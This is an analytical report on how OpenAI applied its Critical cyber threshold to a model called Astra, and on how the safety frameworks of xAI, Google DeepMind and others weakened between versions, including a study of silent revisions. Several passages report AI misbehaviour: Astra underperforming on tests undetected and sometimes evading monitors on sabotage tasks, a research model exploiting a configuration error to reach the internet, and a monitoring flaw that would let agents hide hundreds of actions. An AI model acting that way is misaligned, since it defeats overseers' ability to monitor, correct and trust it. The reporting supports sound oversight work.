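OpenAI based its 7 August notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on a few days of tests and the opinions of experts. The company paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework.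 A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Three days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually, so the company appears to have been deciding only when and on what terms to release it.

By 1 September the evidence was stronger. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI restricted full use of these abilities at release. It first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and a programme for people who defend computer systems was to follow.

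### Did OpenAI write a Critical standard?

OpenAI did not publish a document under that name before the release, and it does not appear to have published one by early December. The strongest argument that it met the requirement relies on two of its posts taken together.

The first is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. OpenAI described stronger isolation for research systems and closer monitoring, and required the strictest level of security for all work involving Astra. Some of these measures were specific enough to check. For example, the company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

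The second is the post of 1 September, in which OpenAI says that safeguards for critical capabilities must prevent malicious users from developing attacks on well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. These sensible aims could form the core of a standard, but OpenAI did not say how reliably the safeguards had to achieve them. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a pass mark set in advance, readers cannot tell whether 91.5 per cent is good enough for a Critical model.

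The dates are also a problem for OpenAI. It published its fullest description of these requirements four days after it restarted the large run and two days before the release. It did not mention any earlier internal standard in its announcements. The rule allows a private standard, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the company wrote the standard first and tested Astra against it, or looked at what Astra's safeguards could do and judged that sufficient.

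OpenAI's later statements suggest that much of this remained unwritten. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It offered "initial guidelines" for such documents and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

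### Did OpenAI revise the framework first?

This promise is easier to check, and OpenAI did not keep it. The April 2025 text was still in force when Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI linked to that version's announcement when it designated the model Critical on 1 September.

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the signs from its upcoming models called for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI could have waited for the new version, but it released Astra under the old one.

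OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December, three months after the release. It has continued to publish accounts of its practices, most recently *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, which covers safeguards from training to release. Such accounts are useful, but they don't replace a policy that states in advance what the company must do and who must approve it. The next Critical model may therefore fall under the same incomplete rule.

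The delay is partly defensible, because a revision written before August would have relied on guesses about a model nobody had tested, and OpenAI learned things from the July incident that it would have wanted to include. But the revision was promised before the threshold so that OpenAI would settle the rules before it had a finished model to apply them to.

### Did development halt?

OpenAI halted some development. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 18 August a "significant number" of jobs involving Astra were still paused. Other Astra training and testing continued under the new controls, as did smaller training runs. Read literally, "halt further development" covers more than the work OpenAI paused.

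However, a literal halt would have been hard to end. OpenAI made Astra safer partly by training it to refuse requests for help with attacks and to respect limits on what it may do, and a ban on all training would have prevented this. The 2023 framework avoided the problem by exempting safety work, and it is reasonable to read the 2025 rule the same way.

OpenAI's account of the smaller runs mostly fits that reading. It said they were meant to assess how models behave, check the safeguards and gather evidence that models act as intended. It also moved safety work to the new, more secure systems first. But it did not claim that all the training it continued was for safety, and outsiders cannot separate the safety training from the rest. A run that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at the tasks it is used for.

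It is also unclear when the duty to halt began. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI has forecast will reach it, but it does not state whether the duty to halt covers a model that only might be Critical. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had resolved that question in favour of caution. On the narrowest reading of OpenAI's rule, the halt applied only once the company had designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI did so in the same post in which it found the safeguards sufficient, so the mandatory halt would have ended as soon as it began.

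OpenAI did not take advantage of that reading. It began restricting work on Astra on 7 August, more than three weeks before the designation, and said it was doing so under the framework. It deserves credit for acting on uncertain evidence. Still, OpenAI chose which activities to stop, and it could have defended stopping more or fewer under the framework's wording.

### How much did the threshold add to the incident?

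The restrictions that summer had two causes, a promise and a security incident. Almost any company whose models had just broken into another firm's systems would have stopped to fix its security, even if its framework had not required it.

The two-week pause was mainly a response to the break-in. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that the pause followed the break-in and was meant to strengthen the training systems. The company gave no dates for the pause, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, places the break-in weeks before the end of July. A pause that began promptly would therefore have ended before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra.

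The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to one event. OpenAI said it was setting higher requirements for the safety and security of the training environment, and both events gave it reason to do so. The run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back slowed OpenAI's research but did not directly delay the model that went on sale in September.

Other measures are much easier to trace to the threshold. OpenAI gave the 7 August finding as its reason for extending monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and for applying its strictest security to the model. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements as a whole. The threshold probably also contributed to the limits on advanced cyber access, although the framework already listed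 restricting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard for High models.

OpenAI gave reporters a slightly different account, saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent, according to Forlini. Forlini also says the framework committed OpenAI to pause at the Critical threshold. OpenAI has some reason to prefer this explanation, because following a plan looks better than responding to an accident. It may also be true of the safeguards, since OpenAI had already been developing some of them for earlier models.

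Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI announced its finding on 7 August, so the finding cannot have delayed the release by more than 27 days. The delay may have been much shorter. Axios noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew when it had planned to release the model, and if the company had always intended to launch in early September, the threshold may not have delayed it at all.

A second incident supports the view that accidents stop OpenAI's training more readily than thresholds do. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing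 our frontier model training environment* describes the result as an offline setting for training and evaluation. OpenAI took these steps without announcing that another model had crossed a threshold.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

Meanwhile, OpenAI was reorganising the staff who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, about a week before the first Astra notice. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web had repeated the story without first asking the company for comment.

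The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree more about what to call the arrangement than about the arrangement itself. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin notes that this fits the reported arrangement, that nobody seems to have lost a job, and that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. The original article argued that no single team now had an overall view, though OpenAI could answer that Jain has one.

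Reorganising the preparedness team would have been more serious under the 2023 framework, which made a dedicated team responsible for running the tests, forecasting risks and sending a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The team could also propose changes to the framework and request an urgent review. The 2025 version does not mention the team and has the advisory group work with "the safety organization leader" instead. OpenAI could reorganise the team without breaking its current policy because it had removed the relevant commitment more than a year earlier.

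The reorganisation makes it harder to know who prepared the case for releasing Astra, and whether that person was independent enough to argue against release. No evidence shows that the reorganisation affected the decision.

### A costly delay, or a rule the company settled for itself

There is a reasonable case that the rule worked. OpenAI ran the tests, announced an unwelcome result within days, and restricted work on a valuable model before it was certain that it had to. Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI then released Astra with stronger protections than any earlier model and withheld some of its most marketable abilities from most customers. If the purpose of a threshold is to make a company stop and improve its safeguards, a few weeks may be enough, and a longer delay would not necessarily have made anyone safer.

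The case against counting this as a constraint is that OpenAI made each decision itself. It defined the threshold, tested the model, wrote the safeguards, chose what to pause and declared the result sufficient. It planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but the framework gave them no power to refuse approval. In its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not report what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether the board's committee had reviewed the decision, so the public does not know whether either objected or asked for changes.

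OpenAI was fairly open about the remaining weaknesses. Its safety overview reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI argued that these results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules overall. That answer may be good enough, but monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had added for Astra, and an independent reviewer might have wanted to resolve the problem before release.

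In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to BNN Bloomberg. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review did not assess the decision to release Astra, but it shows that outsiders with access can find problems that a company's own staff have missed, which is a reason to involve them before a release.

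The Critical rule seems to have constrained how OpenAI handled Astra more than whether it released the model. The finding of 7 August led directly to closer monitoring and tighter security, and some of that work might not have happened so quickly without a threshold to trigger it. But the strongest part of the rule was its default of stopping, and within four weeks OpenAI set that default aside because it judged its own safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from general release that April because of similar hacking abilities, although its policy had no cybersecurity threshold. Two cases are limited evidence, especially when the models and their safeguards differ, but they give little reason to think that the company with the stricter written rule will wait longer.

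## The Seoul deadline and the frameworks of xAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own promises and judged for themselves when those promises fell due. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced, had a fixed deadline. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, each promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

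The signatories were fairly specific about what a framework had to contain. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks became "intolerable" unless it reduced them, and explain how it had chosen those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or release the model. A company could change its approach as the science developed, but it had to tell the public what had changed and why. The signatories also agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

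The companies agreed on no penalty for missing the date and appointed nobody to check their work. Each had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing its framework.

### Who published in time

The UK government added more signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhang and colleagues count twenty signatories in all. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates every published version of the frameworks, so readers can check who met the deadline.

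| First framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| 3 to 11 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, and xAI with a draft |
| 17 February 2025 | NVIDIA |
| None by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Ten of the twenty had a finished framework by the end of the Paris summit. xAI had a draft, and NVIDIA was six days late. The list had grown no further by September 2026, when Zhu still counted twelve companies. The last row of the table may be slightly harsh, since METR (2025) noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to Seoul.

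The deadline clearly had an effect. Six companies published their first framework or draft within nine days, after only two had done so in the previous eight months. Some of the six might have written one eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the summit.

A week after the summit, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the sixteen original signatories against the full text of the commitments. It found that most had fallen short on at least one component, including Meta, even though it had published on time, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

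The companies that published nothing faced little beyond bad publicity. The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty for missing the deadline. The deadline seems to have worked on companies that cared about having a framework to show at the Paris summit, much as the league table of overdue reviews worked on some British departments but not others.

### xAI misses its own date

xAI arrived in Paris with eight pages that left most of the hard decisions for later. In this draft, xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, but gave the limit for each as "X%" with an example next to it. The company said it would choose the actual limits in a future version, and that it planned to release an updated policy "within three months", which meant by 10 May.

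The example limits would have been demanding if xAI had adopted them. On a test of practical virology, the example limit was 15 per cent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent in their own specialities, and the best language models had reached 35.4 per cent by January 2025. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, the example limit was 65 per cent, and GPT-4, by then an old model, had scored 82.2 per cent. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate "only if" Grok, its family of models, stayed within the limits, so it would have had to make a new Grok score lower on these tests than existing models did, for instance by training it to refuse the questions.

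On 20 February xAI (2025) issued a second draft with the same three-month promise, which arguably moved the date to 20 May. It missed both dates. The company did not acknowledge missing the first on its official channels, according to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. The Midas Project drew attention to the lapse, and several news sites reported it, including Dataconomy in Çelebi (2025), *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

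In July, xAI released Grok 4, its most advanced model. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the company had not published a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies such a release. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

The February draft would not have applied to Grok 4. xAI had limited it to "future models not currently in development", and the company later disclosed that it began training Grok 4 around September 2024. The final framework had no such exclusion, so a version with the same scope would have covered Grok 4 if xAI had published it on time. Because xAI missed its deadline, it was able to release the model with no framework in force. Neither draft specified a consequence for lateness, and in practice the company carried on.

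xAI published the final version on 20 August 2025, more than three months late, along with its first model card. The long delay makes it doubtful that the company treated its own date as binding. But it did eventually publish, and the public complaints may have helped.

### From "would" to "may"

The August framework was firmer than the draft in some ways. It covered existing models and described filters xAI was already using to block help with biological and chemical weapons. In February, xAI had only listed filters among safeguards it "may potentially" use. Zhu judged that xAI strengthened ten commitments and added seven between the second draft and the August version.

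Zhu also counted 17 that became weaker or disappeared. Several of these concerned what xAI would do in an emergency or after a bad test result, which are the parts of a framework most likely to require a company to give something up.

| Situation | February 2025 draft | August 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| xAI learns of an imminent and seriously harmful event | It "would immediately notify" relevant law enforcement agencies | It "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted |
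| Leaving a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely | It "would temporarily fully shut down" the system | It "may temporarily fully shut down" the system |
| A model is above a benchmark limit | Its safeguards are not adequate | The safeguards it needs "may depend" on its scores |
| xAI changes its benchmarks or limits | It will publish any material change within a reasonable period | It may revise the list of benchmarks |

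The second row shows that xAI (2025) reserved the right to leave a system running even if it had concluded that doing so would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe.

The draft was already hedged. xAI described the emergency measures as steps it would "potentially" take, and it allowed for releasing a model above a limit if the benefits outweighed the risk, such as a model with strong hacking skills that might help defenders more than attackers. Changing "would" to "may" therefore removed the remaining presumption that xAI would act, rather than a guarantee. This took away the main basis for an outsider to say later that the company had broken its word.

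xAI also dropped a promise to have outside experts, as well as its own staff, attack Grok's safeguards. It still described working with private testing firms and academic researchers to identify where safeguards were needed, but that is a different task from trying to break them.

### Two limits that came and went

In August xAI replaced the "X%" entries with two numbers. xAI could release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

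Anyone with the test results could check whether a model met these thresholds, but they were loose. If a model were exactly at the first limit, with an independent 5 per cent chance of answering each restricted question, a user who asked 20 such questions would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied 49 times in 100 would pass the second test.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. A model might be honest in conversation and still be dangerous when it acts on its own. The post also pointed out that xAI had not said whether its model met the 1 in 20 limit.

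xAI said twice in the August text that it planned to add thresholds based on other tests. It repeated this in December 2025, when it renamed the document to comply with a new California law. In that version xAI (2025) kept both numbers and all the "may" wording in the table above. It also adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where its own had started at more than a hundred deaths.

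Six months later, xAI had removed its two numerical thresholds and added no new ones. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) instead applies "acceptance criteria" with a margin of safety to each risk, but does not state them.

The June text contains a stronger promise than any earlier version, that xAI "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. On paper, this restores the default of stopping that xAI gave up in August 2025. xAI also committed to a full risk assessment at least once a year and to security that accounts for state-sponsored attackers. Under earlier versions, it had aimed only to keep out "a motivated non-state actor".

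But a promise to proceed only when risks are acceptable does little to constrain a company that decides afterwards what "acceptable" means. An employee with a test result of 1 in 10 could tell a manager under the August rule that the model had failed, but under the June rule would have to argue that the result was unacceptable, and the manager could disagree without departing from the framework.

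xAI never explained any of this in public. Zhu looked for a changelog, a post or any other statement about each of the four revisions since the first draft and found none. Two days after publishing the August framework, the company even replaced the file with one that no longer named a government AI safety institute among the organisations that had helped identify topics for its filters, and left the date unchanged. That edit altered no commitment. The larger revisions did, and at Seoul xAI had agreed to give its reasons for such changes.

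Two points in the texts may explain why xAI replaced a crude number with a broader judgment. xAI wrote that good tests for loss of control are hard to build, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The June version also follows the vocabulary of a European code of practice. Neither point explains why the company could not keep the number as a minimum.

### Google DeepMind's research threshold

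Google DeepMind has been more punctual and open than xAI. It published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul commitments, revised it six days before the Paris summit, and issued further versions in September 2025 and April 2026. It gave a public account of every revision. Even so, it made a threshold harder to apply.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025, it changed the definition of one that concerns models that speed up AI research.

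| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" |
| Size of the effect | AI progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x" | AI progress speeds up substantially |
| Point of comparison | "2020-2024 rates" | "Historical rates" |

The number was only an example, and there is no agreed unit for AI progress, so applying the old threshold also took judgment. But the example gave a rough idea of what "substantially" meant. If progress had clearly tripled, a manager could hardly have said that the threshold was still some way off. Under the new wording, one colleague can think that a 50 per cent increase is substantial while another thinks it would take a fivefold one, and both readings fit the text.

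Removing the dates may matter as much. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, and the rate then grew by half each year, to 15, 22.5 and about 34. The rate would be more than double the 2020–2024 level in the second year and more than triple it in the third, but always 1.5 times the previous year's. "Historical rates" might mean either baseline or something in between. Choosing fairly is hardest when progress is accelerating, because the most recent years seem the natural comparison but already include the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to detect. Anthropic's February 2026 definition avoided this problem by naming a fixed period.

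DeepMind also deleted the words "can or", which changed when the threshold applies. Under the old definition, a model that could double the pace of research would have met the threshold before anyone used it that way, so the company could in principle have detected this in testing and prepared its safeguards. Under the new definition, the acceleration must already have happened. One advantage is that it is easier to establish what a model has done than what it could do, but the warning comes later.

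DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. That may be a fair description of the change from "can or has been used" to "has been used", but it is an odd way to describe deleting a number and a date range. Someone who read only the announcement would not have learned that this definition had become vaguer.

How much this matters depends on what follows once a model reaches the level. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepMind undertook to share information with the appropriate government authorities at that point, so a later or less certain crossing could also mean a later warning to governments. In the same revision, the company loosened several other parts of the process:

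- In version 2.0 it said that it would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable, through adversarial testing. In version 3.0 they "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- It replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to tell who decides.
- It allowed decisions about release to take account of marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

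The third change resembles the exceptions that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for cases where rivals have weaker safeguards. The Seoul commitments contain no such exception, although they let companies develop their approach over time.

By Zhu's count, DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, whereas version 3.0 had strengthened seven and weakened, removed or moved 17. A company that wanted only to escape its promises would probably not have made that revision. But for at least several months, DeepMind worked under a research threshold that two honest people could apply to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

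### Does the wording matter if practice stays the same?

A company can rewrite its framework without changing what its staff do. Engineers at xAI might shut down a dangerous system just as quickly whether the framework says they "may" or "would" do so, and researchers at DeepMind might still have a doubling in mind when they judge whether progress has sped up. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They list as a limitation of their study that a written commitment may not reflect actual practice.

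The results still show how vague the frameworks are. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the vagueness was avoidable. All twelve companies, including xAI and Google DeepMind, scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. xAI and DeepMind both scored zero for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. The study also found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", including DeepMind's missing "2x".

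By July 2026 both companies had revised their frameworks again. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reached a similar verdict on the newer versions and the frameworks of three other developers, concluding that they had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

Legal caution could account for some of the softer language. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" even if the company intends to act. This would explain later revisions better than xAI's in August 2025, which came a month before the governor signed the law.

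A little evidence also suggests that practice at xAI improved while its wording weakened. A later update to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that in late August 2025 the company apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt, the standing directions that a model receives before each conversation. The change came within days of the new framework, so finishing the document may have prompted it.

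The reply is therefore plausible, but it does not show that the promises bind companies. If staff behave the same way after a company loosens its wording, something else was guiding them, such as their managers' judgment or fear of a scandal. If their behaviour changes, the old wording was a constraint and the company removed it. Outsiders can't tell which has happened until something goes wrong with a model.

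## A study of how safety frameworks change between versions

Most of what outsiders know about the rewording at xAI and Google DeepMind comes from line-by-line comparisons of the old and new documents. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, published such a comparison of all seven developers that had issued more than one labelled version of their framework. Zhu wanted to know whether the commitments had become stronger or weaker, and how many of the changes a reader could find in the company's own account of the revision.

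### How the comparison works

Zhu collected 43 published versions of frameworks from twelve developers. Nine of these are files that a company replaced without changing the version label. Most of the replacements only corrected details such as spelling or formatting. But one replacement, by Meta in early 2025, narrowed its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones.

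The seven developers had made nineteen labelled revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them commitment by commitment. A commitment is any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, whether the wording is as firm as "must" or as weak as "may". For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the later version and recorded whether the commitment had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved, meaning that it survived only in a separate document or as a non-binding recommendation. Zhu also recorded new commitments. The twelve comparisons produced 710 entries.

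Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording a promise without changing its force did not count. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu classed it as weakened.

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision, such as its changelog or announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta passed this test in April 2026 by stating that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

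Microsoft only partly passed. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. It mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog but did not say that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

OpenAI failed the test in 2025. It had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, but replaced that promise with a clause that leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items in its changelog covers this change.

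### The silent revision rate

Zhu calls a change silent if the company published an account of the revision but did not identify the change in it. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that are silent, and it has a strict and a lenient form:

Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

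The strict and lenient rates differed widely for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework. Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, of which Anthropic had announced 28, partially announced 31 and left out 27. The strict rate, which includes the partially announced changes, is therefore 67 per cent (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 31 per cent (27 of 86).

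Anthropic announced that it was giving up its pause commitment. It also announced that it would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the rule requiring a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold, so Zhu counted that change as partially announced. The unannounced changes included dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and moving commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document.

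Some of Zhu's decisions were generous to the company. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances, and it never mentioned removing that promise. Zhu still counted the removal as announced because the company had said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A reader would have had to compare the two versions to discover that this particular promise was gone.

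The results for all twelve revisions are below. xAI has no rates because it published no account of any revision.

| Revision | Company's account | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | List | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
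| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | Prose | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, first to second draft | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
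| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

Across the eight revisions with an account of the changes, 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient reading. Counting xAI's 88 unexplained changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent.

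These rates depend on how finely one divides a document. Suppose a company changes three testing rules and tells readers only that it has revised its testing methods. That makes three partially announced changes if each rule counts as a separate commitment, but one if the rules are grouped. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

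### What a redline adds

Of the seven developers, only Anthropic publishes redlines, or marked-up copies. It has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu assumed that these five had no silent changes and left them out of the totals.

To test the assumption, Zhu traced the full revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic had also described the revision in two short prose notes. Someone who read only those notes would have missed the change to when a Risk Report must cover a model used inside the company. They would have learned that Anthropic had changed how it uses staff feedback on the reports, but not what the change was.

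Readers of a redline must still work out much for themselves. This one marked 15 passages, six of them purely editorial. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic published nothing that indicated whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Anthropic described the revision as "mostly clarificatory in nature", although it acknowledged some substantive changes to the research threshold. Zhu classed four of the five material changes as weakenings.

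Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. It had a practical reason not to, since a redline of a complete rewrite would have marked nearly every line. But it also didn't list the commitments it dropped or altered, which would have been more useful. In version 3.1, the company promises to record the differences between versions in its changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is one sentence calling the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and a link to the announcement. Zhu put Anthropic's whole account of version 3.0 at 14,274 words, with only three separate items.

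In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues cited the same revision as a good example because Anthropic had published extensive reasoning for it. Both assessments can be right, since Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments but did not list which ones it had loosened.

Zhu found much less difference between lists and prose. The strict rate was 61 per cent for revisions with a list and 70 per cent for those with a prose account. Labelling three of the eight revisions "prose" at random produces a gap that large 13 per cent of the time. Companies that published more items tended to have lower rates, but the correlation of −0.58 could easily arise by chance among eight revisions. It also shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is measured relative to the number of changes they had to cover. The argument for redlines is simpler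 and stronger. Software produces them, so nobody has to remember which changes to include.

### How much weaker did the frameworks become?

Zhu reports that 75 per cent of traced changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share would be much lower if it included the 173 commitments that the companies added.

| Compared with | Share weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|
| Earlier commitments that changed (306) | 75% |
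| All material changes, including additions (about 480) | 48% |
| All earlier commitments, changed or not (about 540) | 43% |

The first figure shows what usually happens to a promise when a company changes it. The second is closer to a measure of whether the documents became weaker overall, and on that measure the record is roughly even. Meta's revision strongly affects this result because it accounts for 57 of the additions. Without Meta, the 48 per cent rises to 55 per cent. The third figure shows that many promises survive, since about 43 per cent of the earlier commitments did not change materially and 14 per cent became stronger. Anthropic's version 3.0 was an exception, which left only nine of 69 earlier commitments intact.

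In 54 cases a commitment became both stronger and weaker. Zhu counted all of these as weakened, which also raises the headline figure of 75 per cent. Counting them all as strengthened would lower it to 58 per cent, so most changes to existing promises would still be weakenings.

These percentages give every changed commitment equal weight, so they don't measure how much protection the public gained or lost. Losing the promise to pause counts as one weakening, and so does losing the list of capabilities to investigate. A new statement that a company "may" do something counts as one addition, although it binds the company to very little.

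### Reports in exchange for limits

Any such count is hardest to make when a company gives up a limit on its own actions and takes on a duty to report, as Anthropic did in version 3.0.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. A company that has committed to pause must stop or openly break its word, but a company that only has a duty to report can release the model and publish its reasons. The report then protects people only if a reader, such as a regulator, a large customer or the company's own staff, is able and willing to act on it.

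Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis of version 3.0, at first disliked the exchange but came to view it more favourably. They valued the reports for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally and for explaining its decisions to go ahead, which no other developer did in a structured way. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They argued that if it had kept the commitment and relied on its exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards, it would have had an incentive to claim that its own models added little risk.

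They also saw a drawback. Releasing a model in breach of a pause commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulatory intervention, but they did not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic admitted that the risk was unacceptable and justified the release anyway.

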